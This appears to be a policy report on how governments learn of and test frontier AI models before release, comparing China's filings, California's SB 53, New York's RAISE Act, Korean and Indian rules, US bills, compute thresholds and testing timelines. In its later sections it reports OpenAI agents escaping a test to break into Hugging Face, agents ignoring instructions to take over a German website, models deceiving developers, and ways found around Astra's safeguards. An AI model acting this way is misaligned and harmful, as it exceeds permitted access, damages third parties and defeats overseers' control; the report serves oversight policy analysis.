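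Officials then run their own tests. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that local CAC staff were asking models from companies including ByteDance and Alibaba batches of questions, many of them about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping. Officials also reviewed training data and safety procedures. An employee of one company said its model had failed the first time for unclear reasons and the whole process took months.

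By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed the national filing, 446 of them that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The total had reached 796 by 28 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* (2026). Completed filings averaged about 37 a month in 2025 and 24 a month in early 2026. Another 481 apps and functions had completed the lighter registration. These figures count only successful filings, so they don't show how many services officials turned away.

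The filing required by the Measures works as an approval, because officials judge the service before it opens and it can't open if they don't respond. A live product must prominently display the name of its model and its filing or registration number, which makes an unapproved service easy to spot.

The system has two large gaps as a check on frontier models. The Measures exempt research and other uses that do not offer a service to the public in mainland China, so a company could use its strongest model internally for months, or offer it only abroad, without filing. The required tests also mainly check the content of a model's answers, so a model could pass them all and still be very good at breaking into computer networks. China has shown that a government can vet hundreds of services before launch, but this is weak evidence that officials could test for dangerous capabilities at the same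 pace.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The 400-billion-parameter model described earlier falls below that threshold, so it would require notice in the EU but no report in California. A model trained with three times as much compute would be covered.

SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires a developer to publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" the release of a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable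 and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts SB 53's public disclosures with those under the EU Act, which go directly to regulators. The law firm adds that developers can comply by including the information in a model card, which many already publish with a new model. For those companies, SB 53 mostly made an existing practice mandatory. It also gives the state no time to prepare, because developers can publish the report when they release the model.

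The reports on internal use could give officials more warning. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own frontier models. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer and the office agree on another reasonable schedule. They are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law, according to Plural Policy.

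Suppose a large developer finishes training a covered model on 23 May 2027, lets its staff use it immediately and releases it on 1 September. If the developer assesses the risks of internal use in June and its next summary is due on 30 June, the state could learn about those risks two months before the release. But the summary covers the developer's assessments of internal use, and the developer need not use it to announce a coming release.

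### New York's RAISE Act

In 2025, New York's legislature passed a tougher bill that would have banned the release of frontier models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to change it. She objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine reports in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, drops the ban and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

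New York's RAISE Act requires the same transparency reports and published safety frameworks as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, with separate channels for reporting serious incidents and risks from internal use. Unlike California's emergency office, the new office can write detailed rules, which is one reason to expect the two systems to diverge. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours in New York, while California generally allows 15 days.

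Large developers must also file a disclosure statement before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York. According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, the statement includes the company's identity, its contact details and, if it is privately or closely held, its owners. Like the FDA's register of food facilities, the statement identifies companies in the business but not their upcoming products.

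The amendments cut the maximum fines from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026). Failing to file the disclosure statement costs $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, which a frontier developer could easily afford.

Neither state has a right to test models, so officials cannot insist on running a model to check a report's accuracy. They can punish a company for failing to publish a report or for making false statements in one.

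### South Korea and India

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 applies to AI systems above a compute threshold. The government's implementing decree sets that threshold at 10^26 FLOP and adds conditions on how advanced and how risky the system is. Developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. They must send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT, but the Act does not require this before release.

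The ministry can investigate suspected breaches, inspect a company's records and order it to stop or correct a violation. A company that disobeys an order faces a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000), but the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The power to give orders is therefore a more serious threat than the fine. Even so, Korean officials may learn of a model no earlier than its users do.

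On 1 March 2024, India's technology ministry issued an advisory telling online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models to Indian users. This followed a political row over how Google's Gemini chatbot had answered a question about Prime Minister Narendra Modi. Start-up founders protested, and a minister said the advisory was aimed at large platforms. On 15 March the ministry replaced it with a version that dropped the permission requirement and asked platforms to label unreliable models.

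The first advisory did not define an under-tested model, describe a test or set a deadline for the government's decision. Its legal force was also doubtful, because it relied on general rules for internet platforms that did not provide for licensing AI models. With these weaknesses, the permission requirement lasted two weeks.

### Two US bills that would require access

In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider whether to keep relying on voluntary cooperation or to require federal testing of some models before release. Two Senate bills would require developers to hand over their models.

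Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate on 29 September 2025. The bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. It would apply to a company as soon as the company took steps to start such a training run. The company would have to take part in the programme and, on request, provide the system's code, training data and weights.

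Companies could not release a covered system without meeting these duties, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. The department would run classified tests, including attempts to bypass safeguards, and give each company a report on the risks it found. Within 360 days of the law's passage, the energy secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, which could include licensing. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

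The bill bans release without participation but does not clearly require approval. A company that had cooperated fully could still release a system even if the tests showed that it could escape human control. But the bill doesn't define participation or set a deadline for testing, so the department could delay a launch indefinitely by arguing that a company had not finished participating until the tests were over.

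Senator Mark Warner's U.S. Senate bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, would set a clearer timetable, requiring developers to give the NSA's AI Security Center access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before putting it on the market. The bill would cover models that perform well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. This definition resembles the one in the 2023 order but has no compute threshold. A new board at NIST would develop tests to decide which capabilities qualify.

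For a launch on 1 September 2027, the NSA would need access by 11 August. If the developer sold the model to selected partners from 1 August, the deadline would probably be 11 July, because the bill refers to introduction into commerce rather than public launch. Operators of critical infrastructure could also use a secure test-bed to see how the model might affect their systems.

The 21 days would be both an access period and a waiting period, but the NSA could not extend them or block the release. Developers would not have to follow its security guidance. They would have to add each model to a public registry before release, though they could dispute whether it belonged there.

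A developer that failed to give the NSA access on time would face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model was available without the agency's guidance. It could avoid prosecution by withdrawing the model and giving access within seven days of a warning. Withdrawal would come too late if the developer had already published the weights.

### The Frontier Act

The Frontier Act, introduced in July 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would do more to let officials stop a dangerous model than to get models to them early. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as SB 53 and would also let developers publish their reports on the day of release. The bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) allows later publication when a developer first releases a model confidentially for security reasons, but the developer must send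 the report to a new Commerce Department official by the start of that release. If partners received a model on 1 August and the public on 1 September, Commerce would have the report a month before the public launch.

Companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years would also file quarterly summaries of their internal-use risks and register with Commerce each year. Registration would cover the company's identity, owners and contacts, much like New York's disclosure statement.

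Each of these companies would also have to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it was following its own published safety framework, and give the auditor access to its staff, systems and unredacted records. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the same period would also need a private verification organisation, licensed by Commerce, to judge whether their safeguards were adequate. The verifier would have similar access, report at least every six months, and have to refer any imminent catastrophic risk to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. It could therefore warn the secretary about an unreleased model, but its regular reports would not have to be timed to a release.

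The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only after a new finding of danger. Unlike an urgent EU order, these orders would not require an apparent breach of the law. The developer could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could also challenge the order in federal court. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

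According to the summary, this would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. It might not have prevented the June export controls on Anthropic, since officials could say they were limiting foreign access instead. The bill includes two of the safeguards that the Center for American Progress wanted for any power to restrict models: judicial review and disclosure to Congress. The Center called the bill an early attempt to address the problem.

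### Would federal law replace the state laws?

Federal law can preempt, or override, state law. A draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June 2026 would have preempted state rules on frontier AI for three years. The Frontier Act has no such time limit. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting.

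Trahan's July summary says the clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act, although the word "new" might seem to spare laws already in force. The summary also names SB 315, a frontier safety bill that Illinois passed shortly before the June draft, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes in *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

Trahan has since changed course. Under a new summary dated 19 November, the federal law would preserve state laws that protect people more and preempt only weaker ones. No revised bill text had followed by late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

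President Trump signed an order against state AI regulation in December 2025, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law. Congress had not passed any of these preemption proposals by late November, so SB 53 remained in force and the RAISE Act was still due to take effect in January.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. It would require companies to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days and to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. The department could order a slowdown or shutdown, and a company that defied an emergency order could face fines of $20 million a day.

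The bill would not give officials notice of an upcoming model. It covers a system only if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million. If the operator offers the system to others, it must also have earned at least $500 million in the previous year. A new model has no sales from the previous year, so the bill would probably not cover it at launch unless officials treated it as part of an older system.

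Lieu and Moran's bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it. They acted two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, which began during an internal test of an unreleased model. Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing.

### After the November elections

No committee appears to have advanced any of the four bills by late November. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists no action after the bill was referred to a Senate committee on the day Hawley introduced it. AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* lists no cosponsors for Warner's bill. The Frontier Act went to two House committees in July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Lieu's bill is before the House Homeland Security Committee.

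Lieu wants Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act in the lame-duck session, before the current Congress ends in January 2027. Any of the four bills not enacted by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control the House in the next Congress, and Lieu will hold the party's fourth-highest post there.

Lieu is also drafting a bill on AI testing, auditing and disclosure that would let states keep stricter rules. This bill may matter more for advance notice, but its text is not public, so it is unclear whether the tests would take place before release or who would run them.

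### The United Kingdom

The UK has no law that requires developers to notify officials or let them test a model before release. A parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill in September 2026. Business Quarter reported in December that Prime Minister Andy Burnham had indicated that international principles should come first (*Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*).

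Burnham's office announced on 30 November that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. An agreement among many countries could reach American and Chinese developers that a British law might struggle to control. But it would take time to negotiate, and meanwhile UK AISI would still depend on developers' consent.

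### The laws and bills compared

| Law or bill | Trigger | Timing | Content | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's filing rules (in force) | Generative AI service for the public | Before the service opens | Company's assessment, then officials' own tests | Service stays closed until officials accept the filing |
| California's SB 53 (in force) | More than 10^26 operations | By release, with internal-use summaries every three months | Public report and confidential summaries | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
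| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | More than 10^26 operations | Company statement before developing or operating a model, report by release | Company details, public report and confidential summaries | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act (in force) | 10^26 FLOP, plus other conditions | No deadline before release in the Act | Results of risk management | Orders to correct a breach, small fines for disobeying |
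| India's first advisory (replaced in March 2024) | "Under-tested" or unreliable AI | Before offering it to Indian users | Request for permission | Permission required, with doubtful legal force |
| Risk Evaluation Act (US bill) | More than 10^26 operations | Before release, with no limit on testing time | Code, data and weights on request | No release without taking part, fines from $1 million a day |
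| Secure AI Development Act (US bill) | Capabilities that pose a serious risk | 21 days before release | The model, including weights | Fines from $100,000 a day, no power to block release |
| Frontier Act (US bill) | More than 10^26 operations | By release, with internal-use summaries every three months | Reports for officials, access for private auditors and verifiers | Emergency orders of up to 45 or 90 days |
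| AI Kill Switch Act (US bill) | Training cost and previous year's revenue | Within 15 days of an incident | Incident report | Orders to slow or shut down a system |

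## Do the triggers catch the right models in time?

Compute thresholds should alert officials to most frontier models, because the biggest developers usually train models above those thresholds. But the thresholds miss some smaller models with dangerous abilities, and they cover a growing number of models that are no longer near the frontier. Timing is a bigger problem, because a duty tied to release does not cover the months in which a developer tests a model and uses it in-house. OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible for the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

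### How a capable model can stay below a compute threshold

For several years, developers improved their models mainly by scaling up pretraining. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that this suited regulators because governments could track the scarce chips and energy that large training runs needed, and officials could roughly predict a model's abilities from the resources used to train it. Several developments have since weakened the link between resources and abilities.

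Better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. The 400-billion-parameter model described earlier took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If the requirement halved every year, an equally capable model would need 9 × 10^24 FLOP two years later, which is below the EU threshold. In 2024 *Certified Safe* estimated that algorithms were improving about as fast as training compute was growing, which was more than fourfold a year. At that rate, the same drop would take one year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who called hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

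Reinforcement learning after pretraining has a similar effect. The developer sets the model problems, such as programming tasks, and rewards it for solving them. OpenAI used this method to teach its o1 model, released in September 2024, to reason before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that a much smaller version, o1-mini, could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although it probably used less than 10^26 FLOP. EU and Californian law both count the computation used for this later training, but that computation can add more ability per operation than pretraining does.

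Distillation can also keep a capable model below the threshold, because the EU does not count the compute used to train the larger model behind it. A developer could use 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train a large model that it keeps in-house, then 5 × 10^24 to distill it into a small model that it sells in Europe. The developer would not have to give notice of the small model, and if the Act does not cover unreleased models, it would not have to report the large one either. The Commission may once have preferred a stricter rule, since *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) cites the Commission in support of counting the larger "teacher" model.

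Users can also get more from a model by letting it reason for longer, or by having it produce many answers and choosing the best. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimated how much training compute a developer could save with each of these methods:

| Method | Saving in training compute | What the EU counts |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation from a larger model | Up to about tenfold | The small model's training and the outputs it learns from |
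| Enlarging a trained model instead of starting again | 20–76% | Probably both stages of training |
| Extra computation at the time of use | About a hundredfold, in return for 100 to 1,000 times more computation per answer | Only the original training |

The last method would raise the cost of a one-cent answer to between $1 and $10, which is too much for a free chatbot but very little for a criminal trying to break into a bank. Many of the techniques available in 2025 also stopped helping after a certain point, according to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). None of the compute-based rules surveyed in *Beyond Training* (2026) imposes a duty based on computation at the time of use. A developer could hardly report the true amount of that computation before training, because customers decide later how long to run the model.

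Other companies can also modify a model after its release. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computation used for pretraining, but the EU generally makes the modifying company responsible for a new model only if the modification takes more than a third. Pistillo and Villalobos note that fine-tuning usually does little for a model's general ability but can greatly improve its performance on narrow tasks. Such an improvement could still be dangerous if the task is finding security flaws.

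### Disputes over what to count

Training compute is also becoming harder to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count the compute used to repeat work after a training run fails, or to try an experimental technique that turns out not to help. The Commission has answered some of these questions, for example by excluding failed experiments, but other governments may answer them differently. The same model could then be above a threshold in one place and below an identical threshold in another.

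Deciding what counts as training is harder for a model that keeps learning while people use it. Counting all of its computation would eventually put almost any popular model over the threshold, but if none of it counted, a model could improve a great deal after release without anyone having to report it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a large model that discovers a more efficient design, which its developer then uses to train a powerful successor below the law's threshold. They ask whether the law should cover the successor because of where its design came from. This has become a practical question, since Anthropic said in November 2026 that it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

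Even when the rules are clear, officials depend on the developer's records. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that companies may not track exactly how much computation they use. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* warns that developers could hide substantial parts of a project if the count leaves out repeated work and abandoned versions. A company close to the threshold would have a reason to hide them.

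### How many models pass the thresholds?

At the end of 2024, there were about 20 models above 10^25 FLOP and none above 10^26, according to Pistillo and Villalobos. By April 2025, there were about 30 above 10^25 and two above 10^26, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), which also forecasts the totals for the end of 2028. Both papers took their counts from the research organisation Epoch AI.

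| Threshold | December 2024 | April 2025 | End of 2028, median forecast | End of 2028, 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 20 | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | None known | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

If the totals grew at a constant rate between April 2025 and the median forecasts, about 65 models would have passed the lower threshold by the end of 2026, and about 11 would have passed the higher one. These are rough figures. The forecast relies on a database of notable models, so it may miss less prominent ones, and it also includes models that developers do not offer in Europe, and image and video models that may fall outside the EU rules.

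The growth makes an absolute threshold less likely to miss the strongest models, as Ball and Ramakrishnan concede. But it also means that officials have to deal with many models well behind the leaders. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an AI safety organisation, wants the AI Office to concentrate its limited staff on the few companies with the most capable models, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

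A threshold could instead be set relative to the largest training run to date. Kumar and Manning considered one that covers models trained with at least a tenth of that run's computation. Their median forecast was that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, which a small office could examine more closely. But developers may not know whether their models are covered, because rivals can keep the size of their training runs secret. The threshold could also exempt a model that can help someone build a biological weapon, just because another company has trained a much larger one.

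### Compute as a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds accept that they are imprecise, but value them because developers can estimate compute before training starts. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, adds that a high threshold automatically exempts small developers, because they can't afford training runs that large.

Like Heim and Koessler, *Beyond Training* and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) favour compute as a first filter. *Beyond Training* stresses that the thresholds do not govern what happens after training.

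If the first filter requires only a short notice, missing a dangerous model is much worse than including too many models. This would favour a low threshold for notice and a higher one, or a test of the model's abilities, for heavier duties. The EU can't easily take this approach at present because its 10^25 threshold triggers both the notice and the full set of duties for systemic-risk models, so lowering it would impose all of those duties on many more developers.

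Lawmakers could also change how they count training computation. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend adjusting the count for distillation, which can reduce the computation a developer needs by up to about tenfold. A small model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP could then count as 2 × 10^25 and require notice in the EU. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests a second, lower threshold, such as 10^24, for models whose later training lets them benefit from extra computation in use. Nearly all leading developers had adopted that kind of training by 2025, so the lower threshold might in practice replace the higher one. Developers could apply either the distillation adjustment or the lower threshold before training, so officials would still get an early warning.

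### Capability triggers

A trigger based on a benchmark, like the US government's classified cyber test, measures danger more directly than a compute threshold does and can exempt a large, harmless model. But it can't be applied until there is a model to test.

Developers can test unfinished models, and *Certified Safe* recommended estimating abilities at checkpoints during training. In the earlier timeline, a test halfway through the 52-day run would happen around 27 April, about six weeks after the compute-based notice was due. A reassuring result would also be provisional. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a model's abilities are hardest to determine during training, which is also when dangerous abilities are likely to appear.

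A benchmark also covers only the risks it measures. *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, by Rosen and O'Brien, collects responses from researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. One of them, Theo Bearman, wanted the government to consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and a model's ability to speed up AI research, when deciding which models to cover. Each of these would need its own tests and an agreed threshold for concern.

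Agreement may be hardest to reach on loss of control. In 2025 Ball and Ramakrishnan pointed out that researchers disputed whether models that deceived their developers in experiments would do the same in ordinary use. The incidents of 2026 make the risk harder to dismiss, but lawmakers can't determine from them what score on which test should trigger a duty.

Capability triggers can also discourage developers from looking for problems. If a worrying test result brings legal duties, a company can avoid them by never running the test. Government testing partly solves this, but only if developers have to hand over their models. Under the voluntary US framework, a developer can choose not to ask whether its model is covered.

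### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to large AI developers rather than to particular models. In their example, it would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or planned to do so in the current one. They estimated that only five to ten US firms were building frontier systems in 2025.

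Their main practical argument is that companies change more slowly than models. Legislators can understand a research budget more easily than a new training method, and would not have to update a spending threshold as often. Setting it high would also spare start-ups and save officials' time.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that some risks do not come from any single model. A spy could steal a company's secret algorithms, or an employee could sabotage its safety systems. Dozens of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large model, even if none of them passed a compute threshold. They compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in the company's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. A drug maker's actions, by contrast, rarely make a medicine more dangerous once it has left the factory.

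The comparison with banks fits the Hugging Face break-in well. OpenAI had meant to isolate its agents from one another and from the internet, but they worked together to attack outside systems. The danger therefore came partly from weaknesses in the company's safeguards and monitoring, which a law aimed at companies could require it to improve.

However, officials can't tell from a spending threshold when a new model is coming, so a law would still need an event, such as the start of a training run, to trigger notification. The threshold could also miss a company that spent $200 million distilling a powerful model and then published the weights. A better design might use spending to decide which companies have to report regularly, and apply a compute threshold to individual models from everyone else. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not rule out such a mixture, although they want lawmakers to rely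 less on rules about models.

### Harm before release

In July 2026, several OpenAI models got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the model mainly responsible was an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. A model of that size almost certainly exceeded the EU's compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. But a law requiring notice 21 days before release would not have required OpenAI to notify regulators, because the company had no plans to release the model.

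GPT-5.6 Sol also played a smaller part. OpenAI had told US officials about the GPT-5.6 models before their launch, but this notice did not prevent an accident in the company's own tests.

The public learned of OpenAI's role from a company blog post on 21 July. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs CSET, wrote that the hack had exposed "a huge blind spot in AI policy" (Toner 2026, *the Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*). The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small European technology companies, complained that Europe had stayed silent.

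European Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them privately about their incidents before making them public, according to a report carried by Euronext. But OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in only on 20 July, so it could have told the Commission no earlier than about a day before the blog post, when the intrusion was already more than a week old.

Another incident took longer to become public. In May, thousands of OpenAI agents allegedly ignored their instructions and took over a German website. The Commission confirmed in September that it was investigating and had received an incident report from OpenAI, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026).

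Incident reports can help officials respond, but they arrive after something has gone wrong and may not cover every case. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Act required a report on the Hugging Face break-in but might not require one for future incidents. The Act exempts testing, except in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how the exemption applies when a model escapes from a test that was supposed to be contained. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, has asked the Commission to explain its position.

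### Notice before internal use

The developer in the earlier timeline finishes training on 23 May 2027 and releases its model on 1 September. If its staff start using the model immediately, they have it for 101 days before the public does. If officials had to be given access 21 days before release, they would get it on 11 August, after 80 days of internal use. California's confidential summaries could reveal some risks sooner, but not necessarily before internal use begins.

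Joe O'Brien of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wants the US benchmarking process to include powerful internal models, even if their developers never plan to release them. Companies may keep a model in-house because it is too easy to misuse, or because they want to use it to speed up their own research. Officials who wait for a release could therefore miss some of the most capable models.

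*Certified Safe* went further and proposed requiring a regulator's permission before a large training run begins. It also noted that a developer might break the rules by using a model internally without approval. Public launches are easy to see, but officials would need inspections, computer records or whistleblowers to discover unauthorised internal use.

Amodei's proposal for a federal law falls between these two. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that companies would have to assess the risks each time they started training a frontier model or began to use one internally. Assessments kept inside a company wouldn't warn anyone else, but if the law also required companies to send them to officials, the officials would hear about a model well before its release.

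Lawmakers would have to decide when internal use begins. OpenAI's agents first gained unintended internet access on 26 May, during training, and attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation in July. A notice due before employees used the model for everyday work might have come too late for both incidents. A law could count safety tests as internal use, but developers test many experimental versions, and a separate notice for each would overwhelm a small office. Requiring notice at the start of training avoids this problem, but officials would learn little from it about what the model can do.

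The gap between training and release may also grow. In November 2026 Anthropic said it had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the filters that detect misuse. The pause protects the public from a model that criminals could exploit, but it can also lengthen the period in which only the company has the model. If the duty to notify is tied to release, delaying the release also delays the notice to regulators.

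Anthropic is trying a wait at the start of that period. For 14 days after it finishes training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at improving future models. Amodei called this an experiment and said the wait might get longer.

The wait is voluntary and applies only to research on improving future models, so it would not by itself prevent an accident during a safety test. If the law also required notice and access when training ended, officials would have two weeks to examine a model before it began helping to build its successor.

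## How much can a government test before release?

A government that has its tests ready can learn a lot about a frontier model in one to three weeks, including whether it has obvious dangerous abilities. Showing that a model lacks such abilities takes longer, and some questions can't be settled before release. In the documented cases from late 2025 and early 2026, British and American officials had about a week with each model, though in one case they had only three working days. Under the EU's Code of Practice, outside evaluators should normally get at least 20 business days.

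### The steps of a test

Testers first need secure access. They usually query the model through an API, so the weights stay on the developer's servers. Setting this up may take only a day or two if contracts and accounts already exist, but negotiating new terms can take months, as ENISA found with Mythos 5.

Testers then choose tasks that match the risk they are investigating. A team can run an existing set of questions within days, but a new test takes weeks to design and debug. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that testers with three weeks or less can often find only obvious weaknesses. They usually have no time to adapt their methods or repeat failed tests.

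Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received its first version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before the launch. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it expected that the experiments it needed would take a long time to develop. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes this explanation from the system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model and its tests.

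Testers also have to get the best performance out of the model, which researchers call elicitation. They improve its instructions, give it tools and let it try repeatedly. Poor elicitation can make a dangerous model look safe. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two sets of hacking tests on Astra. In tests by Irregular, an outside security company, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges but never broke into a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts gave it web access and up to 64 helper agents, and told it to attack a widely used browser. After 29 hours it had an attack that worked on a version without some of the usual protections, and after another 12 hours it had adapted the attack to the official release. The results aren't directly comparable because the targets differed, but anyone who saw only Irregular's results could have underestimated the model.

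To interpret a model's score, testers also need to know how people do on the same test. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological threats, gave virology questions to 36 experts, who averaged 22.1%. OpenAI treats 31%, roughly a strong expert's score, as a warning level on this test. Astra scored 55.8%. Recruiting dozens of specialists probably takes weeks, but testers can reuse the human scores for later models.

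Finally, testers report to the developer, ideally while there is still time to make changes. METR, a nonprofit that measures how well models work on their own, received its first version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025. It shared preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. Six days may be enough to block a newly discovered way around the safeguards, but probably not to retrain a model.

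### How long testers have had

In its first year, UK AISI tested several models before release and began joint testing with its American counterpart. In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Testing times since then have varied widely.

| Model and release | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
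| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | Less than a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days |

All rows but the last come from system cards and test reports that miclchen collected with the help of an AI model and partly checked by hand. The list leaves out models with no published testing time, so it may not be typical. A week of access may also include less than a week of testing. CAISI's week with Opus 4.5 included "at least 2–3 days of red-teaming".

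Even the longest of these tests covered only some of the risks. METR did not assess whether GPT-5 could help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or whether it behaved as its developer intended. UK AISI measured abilities that could help Astra evade monitoring, such as solving problems without writing out its reasoning, but did not directly test whether it evades monitors. The agency also could not complete the monitoring tests in which the model works as an agent, and said that limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis.

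Sometimes a tester gets no time with a model before release. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, UK AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before its launch, although similar American organisations did.

### Did testing change the release?

The UK government says developers use UK AISI's findings to strengthen their safeguards. In the Astra system card, for example, OpenAI says it asks outside testers for full records of successful attacks so that it can reproduce and block them. Four private companies found no way around Astra's safeguards that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious flaw, but OpenAI's own automated searches found new ones, which got the model to help develop software attacks. OpenAI added defences against them.

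Outside tests can also support a developer's judgement. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 remained well below its human engineers at AI research, and METR's results were consistent with that. This is useful to a government that would otherwise have to rely on the company's assessment alone.

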